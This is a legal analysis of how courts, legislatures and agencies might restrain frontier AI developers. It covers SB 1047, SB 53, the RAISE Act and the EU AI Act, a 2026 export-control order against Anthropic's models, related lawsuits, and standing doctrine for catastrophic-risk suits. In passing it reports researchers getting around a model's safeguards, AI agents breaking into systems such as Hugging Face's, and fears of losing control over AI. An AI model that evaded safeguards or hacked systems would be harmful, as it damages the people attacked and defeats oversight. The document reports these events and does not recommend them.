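The U.S. Supreme Court made the argument for restraint in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). Several states, New York City and three land trusts had sued five power producers under federal public nuisance law, asking a judge to cap the companies' carbon dioxide emissions. The Court rejected the federal claim because Congress had already given the Environmental Protection Agency power over those emissions. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg added that an agency is better equipped than a judge to regulate emissions, because a judge cannot commission scientific studies, convene a panel of experts or ask the public to comment on a proposed rule, and must decide on the evidence the parties present. Some state courts have similarly deferred to legislatures when rejecting opioid nuisance claims.

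A request for a preliminary injunction makes this problem worse. The facts in the Hulk Hogan case were simple, yet the judge took about two weeks to learn that he had granted a restraining order to people with no authority to ask for it. A judge asked to halt work on new models would probably have to rely on statements from a few experts, news reports and executives' public remarks.

Agencies do not necessarily know more than judges, though. According to Fortune (2026), Justice Department lawyers argued in July 2026 that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that there are limits to what the Defense Department can evaluate. The lawyers were defending that department's decision to label Anthropic a security risk, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty. But if they were right, agencies have less of an advantage over judges than Ginsburg's reasoning suggests, at least until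 they build up the expertise.

Supporters also say rules should bind a whole industry. An injunction generally binds only the defendants and people acting with them, while a statute also covers their rivals and future companies. President Trump went further in a December 2025 executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard—not 50 discordant state ones", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Daniel Perez, the speaker of Florida's House, also said AI regulation was better left to the federal government.

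An early order to halt an AI system can also harm people who are not in court. Judges weigh harms before granting such an order, but they hear mostly from the parties. A software firm that relies on a new model is not represented, nor is a patient who might benefit from a drug that the model helps to find. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a similar complaint about legislation, telling California's legislators that their AI safety bill would "hinder innovation and investment". It invests in AI companies, so its prediction is not neutral, but a halt would still do harm, even if less than investors say.

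Not all of these concerns favor legislators over judges. Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, was worried about hasty statutes. She told the Journal that "we don't quite understand what technology is doing to society", and that anyone who writes laws without that knowledge is "legislating from the hip". A statute is still easier to debate beforehand than a court order, and legislators can amend it without waiting for an appeal.

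The biggest weakness in the case for deference is the lack of a federal regulator to defer to. In *American Electric Power*, an agency could act under a statute that Congress had passed. When Florida went to court in September 2026, Congress had not enacted the national standard that Trump wanted, and no federal agency had a general power to approve or stop the training of frontier models. The Supreme Court also left open in that case whether the states could sue under state nuisance law, the kind of law that plaintiffs are using against AI developers. Without a regulator, deferring to legislatures leaves the decision to the companies for now.

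Florida's politics complicate this reply. Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI "bill of rights" for consumers and minors in December 2025. The state Senate passed it, but the House did not. His attorney general, James Uthmeier, then asked a judge for an order that went much further in one respect, because it covered the development of new models, which the bill of rights, as the Journal describes it, did not. A critic could fairly say that Uthmeier was seeking more from a court than his side could get from the legislature. Uthmeier could answer that the legislature had already passed the Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and told him to enforce it. That answer justifies action against OpenAI's advertising better than it justifies a ban on building models.

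### SB 1047 and enforcement before harm

Legislators can also decide that courts should act early. California's nearly did so in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against mass casualties and against cyberattacks causing more than $500 million in damage. An early version would have let the attorney general sue a developer for negligence before any catastrophe, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*. Lawyers call this pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action against a breach or danger before it injures anyone.

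An attorney general using that power would have had a good answer to the argument about competence, because legislators would have created the duty and a judge would only have applied it. But negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, and in 2024 nobody had settled what reasonable care against an AI catastrophe required. A judge would have had to decide that by weighing competing expert testimony, much as in a nuisance case.

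Anthropic objected to SB 1047 on roughly this ground. In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the bill to hold developers responsible for causing catastrophes and to drop enforcement before harm occurs (Los Angeles Times, 2024). It reasoned that the catastrophes were still hypothetical, that developers were still learning which precautions worked, and that the threat of liability would push them to find good ones. Relying on liability after the fact is reasonable for moderate harms but weaker for the harms SB 1047 addressed, because a company cannot pay more than it has, and a company that expects a disaster to bankrupt it has little more to fear from a larger one.

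Wiener accepted several changes in August. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could seek civil penalties only if harm had already happened or public safety was in imminent danger, according to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*. The amended bill also replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones.

Accounts conflict on when the attorney general could still seek an injunction. Consumer Watchdog wrote that this was now possible only after a catastrophe. In a second letter that August, Anthropic (2024) said that the attorney general could still enforce the entire bill by injunction "including before any harm has occurred". Anthropic's reading is more likely to be right, because the company had asked for the change and would probably have noticed if it had won it, and because the condition about harm applied to penalties. Anthropic thought the remaining power was much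 narrower than before but "still a vector for overreach".

The final bill therefore separated orders from penalties, a distinction missing from most of the 2026 arguments. A developer that broke its safety duties could face an order to comply even if it had hurt no one, but it would owe a penalty only if it had caused harm or an imminent threat. The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9, and the Senate approved it the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

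Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he criticized the bill for covering models according to their cost and the computing power used to build them. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public.

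The veto is weak evidence that an elected official decided to keep courts away from frontier development, though the companies in the San Francisco case may cite it that way. Newsom rejected one bill for covering the wrong models, and the veto left existing law unchanged, including the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. But the episode does help the companies by showing how hard it is to write rules for frontier models. Legislators spent months arguing over which models to cover, what developers should have to do and when the attorney general could sue, and still produced a bill that the governor thought missed the danger. A judge deciding a motion for a preliminary injunction would have to settle the same questions in weeks.

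### The laws that followed

SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic endorsed the bill, contrasting its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and a developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a violation even if nobody gets hurt. Like the early version of SB 1047, the law allows enforcement before harm occurs, but the judge compares what a company did with what it promised and does not have to decide what would have been safe.

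The penalty section of SB 53 provides for fines but not for a halt. For a company spending tens of billions of dollars a year, $1 million is a small cost. The attorney general might seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, using the SB 53 violation as the basis, but the order would most naturally require the company to follow its own framework, so the order would do little if the framework was weak.

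New York made a similar retreat. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators first passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have let the attorney general seek injunctions and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

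The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator much more direct power. Under Article 93, the European Commission can call on the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can first open a dialogue with the company and accept binding commitments instead. A company that ignores such a measure risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This comes closest to what people who favor expert agencies want, which is a specialist body that acts before harm, under published rules, across a whole industry. The United States acquired a similar power in June 2026, but with almost none of those features.

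### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the U.S. Commerce Department sent a letter telling the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everybody. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), it did so within hours, and this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

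The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. But Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. It later reported that in the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every model it tested could do the same, including some much weaker ones.

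Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests.

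Part of this supports the case for agencies. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards, engineers changed the product, and the two sides agreed on terms in under three weeks. It is hard to imagine a court supervising that work at that speed. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the center's researchers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the order took offline a model whose existing safeguards the government's own testers rated highly, though Anthropic did not report what they thought of the order.

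In most other respects the government's procedure was worse than a court's. A federal judge who issues a restraining order without notice must give reasons and work within the 14-day limit. Anthropic said Commerce's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The restrictions lasted 18 days without any ruling on whether they were lawful. They also applied to only one company, and Rozenshtein cited reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order.

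The legal basis was shaky too. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. It also casts doubt on whether answering a user's prompt exports a model, since the user never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible on its face, but he noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access by foreigners. The House evidently did not think existing law clearly covered such access.

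Anthropic complied but objected to the process. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block models that third-party assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism. In July 2024, by contrast, the company had wanted California to drop pre-harm enforcement. It worried about officials acting arbitrarily both times, but had much better evidence for that worry in June.

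The strongest version of the case for legislatures is Rozenshtein's conclusion that Congress would have to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government was going to switch models on and off. The June order suggests that an agency is better than a court only when a statute requires the agency to give reasons, follow a standard and treat companies alike.

### Legion's lawsuit

The order also hurt people outside the dispute. Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds software for lawyers, had made Fable 5 central to its product, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to vacate the order and signaling that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

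Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, and cited its own contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It called its harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", saying that AI was moving so fast that Legion could never regain the ground it lost while the model was unavailable (Business Standard). Money can normally make up for lost business, so this was an ambitious claim. But a developer facing a court-ordered halt could make the same claim, probably with better evidence.

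No judge decided whether Legion was right. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had raised the question of the government doing the same to a company like OpenAI, and that question remains open. Fortune (2026) described the possibility of the government turning Anthropic's models off again as a risk to Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public.

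### Orders against specific breaches

Legion's suit was the kind that defenders of narrow orders look for. The plaintiff had suffered a loss of its own, named the statute it thought the defendant had broken, and asked the judge to undo one order, not to set national policy on AI exports. Preferring narrow orders is closer to judges' everyday practice than to a theory anyone campaigns for. The best recent example also involved Anthropic.

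Anthropic negotiated with the Pentagon over a $200 million contract, but the talks failed because the company wanted guarantees that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Defense Department then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which required defense contractors to certify that they did not use Claude in military work. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using it. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction against these measures, according to Mint's *Anthropic vs Pentagon*.

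At the hearing, Lin said everyone agreed that the Pentagon was "free to stop using Claude" and find another supplier. The case was about whether the government had broken the law in how it excluded the company, which she could decide without an opinion on autonomous weapons or on how far the military should rely on AI. In August she permanently blocked the designation. A parallel case under a different statute was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington, and MeriTalk contrasted its outcome so far with the one in Lin's case.

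Acting only on specific breaches answers much of the argument from competence. A judge who enforces a specific rule is carrying out the legislature's decision, so the charge that courts are making policy is much weaker. The judge can also decide with less evidence, because the question is whether the defendant broke the rule, rather than whether frontier AI is good for humanity. The defendant's rivals are subject to the same rule, even if nobody has sued them yet. An order that forbids only the breach also doesn't affect most customers.

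If courts acted only on specific breaches, some claims in the 2026 suits would survive and others would fail. A judge could grant Florida's requests about misleading advertising and children's data, which concern particular duties, without deciding anything about OpenAI's research. The request to stop the development of "any" model would fail. In the San Francisco case, the hacking claim would survive, and a judge who accepted it might order a developer to keep agents it is testing off the open internet, or to report a breach within a day. The claims against building superintelligence would fail.

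People who want a halt would get less than they asked for, but they might get it sooner. Suppose, under California's sliding test, that an order to isolate agents under test would cost the developers $1 billion and that the plaintiffs have a 60 percent chance of winning. The judge should grant the order if it would prevent more than about $670 million of expected harm (0.4 ÷ 0.6 × $1 billion). The full halt in the earlier example would have had to prevent more than $1.8 trillion. The plaintiffs could support the smaller figure with the damage that agents have already done or nearly done, without having to persuade a judge to believe an estimate of the chance of human extinction.

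Supporters of a halt can reply that narrow orders will never reach the greatest danger if it comes from conduct that no specific rule forbids, such as training a more capable model behind closed doors. They can also say that public nuisance is a legal duty like any other, and that legislators wrote it in general terms because they could not foresee every danger. The disagreement is then about how specific a breach has to be. *IT Corp.* gives some support to requiring breach of a specific rule, since the county won its presumption of harm by relying on an ordinance that banned particular waste at a particular site. But the court was explaining when a government gets that presumption, and did not say that general nuisance claims could never support an early order.

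Narrow orders can also come too late or do too little for the party that wins them. By June 2026, while Lin's preliminary injunction was in force, the Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to other suppliers, and her final ruling did not require it to switch back. Similarly, an AI developer could comply with an order about one testing method and carry on with the rest of its program. Legislators could solve part of this problem by writing more specific duties, such as a requirement to pass an outside safety review before training a model above a certain level of capability. A court could then stop a developer that skipped the review without having to judge the model itself.

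## Who may sue over a danger to everyone

A court can enforce a legal duty only if someone with the right to sue brings a case over its breach. When a chemical plant poisons one family's well, that family clearly has the right. The right is harder to establish when a danger falls on everyone alike, because a judge will wonder why this plaintiff, rather than voters and their representatives, should decide what to do about it. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a man who sued over the pace of the company's work wrote that he was worried about the world "our children and grandchildren inherit". That worry is a good reason to pass a law, but every parent shares it, so it doesn't show why he in particular should be able to sue.

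Sharing a danger with everyone else does not by itself bar a person from suing. In *United States v. SCRAP* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that if it did, nobody could challenge the government actions that hurt the most people. A disaster that killed everyone would injure each person as concretely as a car crash. The bigger difficulty is that the disaster has not happened, so people who fear it can show a judge only a probability of harm, not an existing injury like a poisoned well.

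### Injury, causation and redress

The US Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court derived its test of injury, causation and redress from those words and set it out in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The injury must be concrete and personal to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent.

Disputes over standing to sue for future harm are mostly about the word "imminent". In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that widened the government's power to intercept foreigners' communications. They thought the government would probably intercept their calls to clients and sources abroad, and some had started flying overseas to talk in person. The Court ruled against them 5–4, holding that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs' fear rested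 on a chain of guesses about whom the government would target, which of its powers it would use and whether it would succeed. Paying for flights did not give them standing, because plaintiffs cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is too uncertain to sue over.

The Court conceded in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead. A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), it treated the two phrases as alternatives. An anti-abortion group wanted to criticize candidates in Ohio, where a congressman had already filed a complaint against it under a state law on false campaign statements. The Court unanimously held that the group could challenge the law before being prosecuted. The Court has never said what probability makes a risk substantial.

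Under *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), whether plaintiffs can sue over a risk of harm depends on the remedy they want. A credit reporting company had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent the false reports of 1,853 class members to businesses. The other 6,332 could not collect damages for the risk that it might send theirs. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a person exposed to a risk of future harm may seek an injunction against it if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". Plaintiffs who seek an injunction against an AI company can therefore rely on a risk of future harm if it meets that standard.

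Plaintiffs, however, need standing for each order they request. Hugging Face has a concrete injury from the July 2026 break-in, so it could easily sue for damages. To get an injunction in federal court, it would also have to show that another break-in was likely. The Supreme Court held in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983) that a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could not seek an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that they would probably choke him again. Even if Hugging Face could show that another break-in was likely, its injury would support an order about agents that hack, but would be a poor basis for a ban on building superintelligence.

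### A cancer risk of 1 in 129,000

Lower courts have sometimes accepted surprisingly small risks as grounds to sue. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty protecting the ozone layer, required developed countries to stop producing the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, except for critical uses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed 16.8 million pounds of new production and consumption that year. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, thought the country should use up its stockpile first and sued in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It argued that a thinner ozone layer would give some of its members skin cancer.

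In March 2006 the court dismissed NRDC's challenge to an EPA rule because it found the danger too speculative, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006). By August it had changed its mind, after the EPA's own expert said that lifetime risk made more sense than the annual risk the judges had first used. An industry expert put a person's lifetime chance of developing nonfatal skin cancer because of the rule at 1 in 200,000, and the EPA's expert put it at 1 in 129,000. Judge Randolph (2006), in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, inferred that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would get cancer, and held that this was enough for standing. NRDC still lost, because the treaty decisions it relied on were not law that a federal court could enforce.

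The size of NRDC's membership mattered, so the case may help people who fear an AI catastrophe less than it first appears to, even though many of them put the risk far above 1 in 129,000. If half a million people each have an independent 1 in 129,000 chance of cancer, the chance that at least one of them gets it is about 98 percent, or about 92 percent with the industry's figure. A catastrophe would strike all of a group's members or none of them, so if its probability is 1 in 129,000, that is also the chance that some member suffers, however large the group is. Unless a court looks only at each member's own risk, plaintiffs suing over extinction need a much higher probability than NRDC did.

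Randolph limited the ruling by expressing no opinion on whether courts should use numbers at all. He warned that plaintiffs could present any hypothetical injury as an "increased risk". He also noted that the appeals courts disagreed about whether a small but scientifically demonstrable risk of serious illness was enough to sue.

His court was soon stricter with Public Citizen, one of the four nonprofits in the San Francisco suit. The group, which then had 130,000 members, argued that a federal standard for tire-pressure warning systems was too weak and would lead to more crashes. The D.C. Circuit (2007) asked it for more evidence. Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote that the group had to show both a substantially increased risk of harm and a substantial probability of harm with that increase taken into account. The D.C. Circuit (2008) concluded that Public Citizen had not met this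 test.

In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument based on numbers. The Sierra Club argued that, with more than 700,000 members, some would surely visit forests where the government planned to sell timber. Justice Antonin Scalia required the plaintiffs to identify particular members who would be harmed. In a 2010 paper on the case, the law professor Bradford Mank expected this requirement to matter most in the Ninth Circuit, which had been more generous to plaintiffs in cases about government procedure. *Summers* is a smaller obstacle in a suit about extinction, because a group could name any of its members as someone at risk.

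### The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer in Hawaii, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish citizen, sued in federal court in Honolulu to stop the Large Hadron Collider. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had built the collider, a ring 27 kilometers around, under the French-Swiss border to collide particles at higher energies than any earlier machine. The plaintiffs feared that it might make a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. They also feared that it might make a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that would convert everything else into more of itself, or a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle that might set off a runaway reaction. A safety group at CERN had found no basis for these fears.

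The plaintiffs, Wagner and Sancho, first had to find a defendant they could sue. Treaties protect CERN from lawsuits in its host countries, and that immunity defeated a suit in Switzerland (Johnson 2009, *The Black Hole Case*). The immunity does not apply in American courts, but a judge there could hear a case against CERN only if it had a sufficient connection to the United States. Wagner and Sancho therefore sued mainly the American agencies that had helped pay for the collider. According to Conflict of Laws' *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*, they added CERN to save expense, without knowing whether it would appear in court.

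They also needed a law that the agencies had broken, and they chose the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions". Johnson points out that a victory would only have required a pause while the agencies wrote an environmental impact statement, though the delay might have given opponents time to win over the public.

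On 26 September 2008 Judge Gillmor (2008) dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, without needing to decide whether the plaintiffs had standing. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10 percent of the government's estimate of the construction cost. It had agreed to help build 38 of roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets, and it sat on CERN's council as an observer without a vote. She held that this was too little money and control to make the collider a major federal action, so she lacked jurisdiction. She acknowledged that scientists disagreed and that the debate mattered to people other than physicists, but said that Congress had not passed the Act to have federal courts settle it.

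Wagner appealed. A group of physicists, including two Nobel prizewinners, filed a brief against him, partly because they thought he had misrepresented an earlier submission of theirs as supporting him. According to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), they argued that his injury was speculative and that the collider would carry on even if the United States withdrew its funding.

Three Ninth Circuit judges ruled unanimously against Wagner on 24 August 2010. Their opinion, *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), applies the standing test from *Lujan* in a few paragraphs. The judges found no injury, because Wagner had alleged only "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear is not an injury. The American government had not caused the danger, because CERN controlled the collider. A ruling in Wagner's favor would not have helped, because nobody had properly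 served CERN with the lawsuit. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) reports that the collider had by then been running since the previous November, at half its planned energy. Wagner said he would seek further review.

A German woman living in Zurich asked a court in Cologne to make Germany, a member of CERN, press for lower collision energies. After losing there and on appeal, she complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010). The judges did not require her to wait for a final judgment in the lower courts, because the collider would reach the energy she feared before then. They also said that the graver the danger to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act, a principle that would help any plaintiff who fears a catastrophe. But they refused to take up her complaint because she had not coherently explained how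 the harm would come about. The dissenting scientists she relied on claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. Johnson reports that the European Court of Human Rights turned down another request for interim measures in a short email that gave no reasons.

The companies in the San Francisco case can quote the Ninth Circuit's line about speculative fear, but the comparison with the collider case only partly favors them. The ruling is unpublished and does not bind other judges. The nonprofits have sued the companies that build the models, so an order would reach the people who control them. Rival developers could carry on, but the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that relief can be enough for standing even if it only slows a danger. Almost every expert on the collider thought it safe, while some leading experts on frontier AI, including people who run the companies,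 think it could be catastrophic. The agents' break-ins give the nonprofits at least the first part of an account of how the harm would happen, which the German complainant lacked. But the nonprofits don't have an agreed model like the one in NRDC's case, where both sides started from the same calculation and argued about what it meant.

### Should a probability count as an injury?

The argument for counting probabilities is that many real harms can be seen in advance only as probabilities. Suppose a pollutant gives each of 300 million people an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying. About 300 people will die, but none of them can show beforehand that death is likely, and afterward nobody will know which deaths the pollutant caused. If a small risk never counts, nobody can sue in time. In his *Clapper* dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer cited NRDC's case as one of many in which courts had acted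 on risks well short of certainty. Mank preferred to test whether the threat was "realistic". Andrew Hessick went further in *Probabilistic Standing* (2012), arguing that the size of a risk should not determine whether a federal court has the power to hear a case. A judge can still refuse an injunction against a trivial risk.

Scalia made the classic argument on the other side in a 1983 article, before he joined the Supreme Court. He thought courts existed to protect individuals and minorities from the majority, and that a majority facing a common danger could protect itself by voting. Kavanaugh's objection in the tire case was more practical. He reasoned that almost every agency decision raises or lowers somebody's risk a little, so if a small increase were enough to sue, nearly anyone could challenge nearly any regulation, and judges would end up supervising the whole government.

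Both arguments are strongest when the defendant is a government agency, because they concern keeping judges out of the executive's work. They apply less well to a private company whose conduct no agency has reviewed. The Court has nevertheless applied the same test to private defendants, as in *TransUnion*, where Kavanaugh reasoned that private plaintiffs are not accountable to voters and should not enforce the law on everyone's behalf.

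Scalia's confidence in majorities also assumes that they will have time to react to the danger. Voters can correct a bad tire standard after some crashes, but they would have no such chance after an irreversible loss of control over AI. Hessick's approach therefore seems better for catastrophic risks, though federal courts have not adopted it. Under his approach, a plaintiff would still have to prove irreparable harm to get an injunction, but the judge would decide on the evidence of danger instead of dismissing the case at the start.

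### State courts and states as plaintiffs

The U.S. Constitution's "case or controversy" requirement limits who may sue in federal court, but it does not bind state courts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989). California's constitution has no such clause, so whether a plaintiff may sue there depends mostly on the statute or common-law claim it uses. This is one reason to file a suit about a danger to everyone in San Francisco Superior Court.

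The simplest plaintiff is a government. A state's suit on behalf of its residents is called a *parens patriae* action, Latin for "parent of the country". In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), Georgia complained that fumes from two smelters in Tennessee were destroying forests and crops across the border. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that the state had its own interest in its land and air, separate from the interests of its landowners. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), the Supreme Court described this interest as covering the health and economic well-being of residents in general. An interest that general would disqualify an individual plaintiff. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a climate case, the Court gave Massachusetts special consideration because it was a state losing coastline to the sea.

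Florida therefore has little trouble with standing. Its attorney general says in his complaint against OpenAI that he is suing to "protect the citizens of this State" and to abate a nuisance. In California, the attorney general, a district attorney or San Francisco's city attorney could have brought the nonprofits' claims and avoided the argument about standing, but none had joined when the nonprofits sued. Residents cannot force a prosecutor to sue, so this route depends on who holds office and what they care about. Elon Musk had a more personal stake in his suit against OpenAI because he had given it money.

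### The special-injury rule

The special-injury rule for private plaintiffs in public nuisance cases is almost as strict as the federal test. It comes from a 1536 English case about a blocked highway. One judge thought only the king's criminal courts should deal with the obstruction, since it inconvenienced everybody. Another judge, whose view prevailed, replied that a man who fell with his horse into a ditch dug across the road should be able to sue, because he had suffered more than the inconvenience of a longer journey. California's version of the rule, section 3493 of its Civil Code, requires the nuisance to be "specially injurious" to the plaintiff.

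To sue over a public nuisance, a private person normally needs a special injury, not just more of the same harm that everyone else suffers. In *Venuto v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1971), a California appeals court ruled against people who said that emissions from a fiberglass plant had irritated their lungs, because the rest of the community breathed the same air. *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994) is closer to a suit over a future catastrophe. Owners of property near an airport feared that its fuel tanks might explode. The court held that their fear was not a special injury, since others around the airport faced the same danger.

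On this reasoning, a fear of extinction could never qualify, because nobody would suffer it differently from anyone else. A company hacked by an AI agent would have a better claim, because its injury would differ from the public's worry, just as the rider's fall differed from other travelers' detour.

The nonprofits try to avoid the rule in section 3493 by borrowing nuisance law through the Unfair Competition Law (UCL). In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the Supreme Court of California allowed a private company to use the UCL against shops that sold cigarettes to minors, though only prosecutors could enforce the underlying criminal statute. The defendants will probably answer that nonprofits should not be able to escape section 3493 by bringing the same claim under another name. The 1998 decision makes that argument difficult, but it did not involve a nuisance or an attempt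 to stop a line of research.

### Lost money and diverted resources

The UCL's own requirement that a private plaintiff have lost money or property comes from Proposition 64, a 2004 ballot measure. The Supreme Court of California ruled in *Amalgamated Transit Union v. Superior Court* (2009) that an association must meet the requirement itself and cannot rely on its members' losses. The nonprofits therefore need losses of their own and cannot use the NRDC approach of counting members at risk.

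The AI safety groups point to resources they say they diverted to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants*. Whether that diversion counts as an injury depends heavily on the court.

In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association challenged an insurer's policy of pressing doctors not to refer patients outside its network. The association's staff had spent roughly 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy and advising doctors about it. The Supreme Court of California held that this time counted as money or property. An organization can sue if it spends resources to counter a practice that threatens a genuine mission it already had, and if the spending is separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

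A year later the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to make the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. They said they had spent time and money on studies, petitions and public education, which took resources from their other work. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for all nine justices, held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against the defendant's action.

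In the abortion case, *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), Justice Kavanaugh distinguished *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), on which lower courts had built the diversion theory. In *Havens*, an apartment owner lied to a Black woman about whether apartments were available, and a housing group could sue because the lies directly interfered with its counseling of people looking for homes. A federal judge would see much of what the California doctors' association did in response to Aetna as like the advocacy in the abortion case.

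The nonprofits should therefore do better in San Francisco than in federal court, but they must still show spending that predates their preparations for the suit. Staff time that Heat Initiative spent helping parents deal with existing chatbots would be a plausible loss, but it would relate to products already on sale and would only weakly support a ban on training new models. The Alliance for Secure AI has the closest connection to the subject, but the companies can argue that it already planned to work on AI safety, so the models did not divert it from other work.

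The companies can also challenge the California rule. Proposition 64's stated purpose was to stop suits by people without an injury under "the standing requirements of the United States Constitution", and the federal meaning of those words narrowed in 2024. The nonprofits can reply that voters adopted federal law as it stood in 2004, and that *Aetna* interprets a California statute. Only California's high court can overrule *Aetna*, so a trial judge in San Francisco has to follow it for now.

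### If the case moved to federal court

The companies might try to move the case to federal court, as OpenAI did in Florida, but they would need a reason for a federal court to hear it. The complaint relies on California law, and several of the companies have their headquarters in California. Defendants cannot move a case out of their home state's courts merely because the plaintiffs come from somewhere else.

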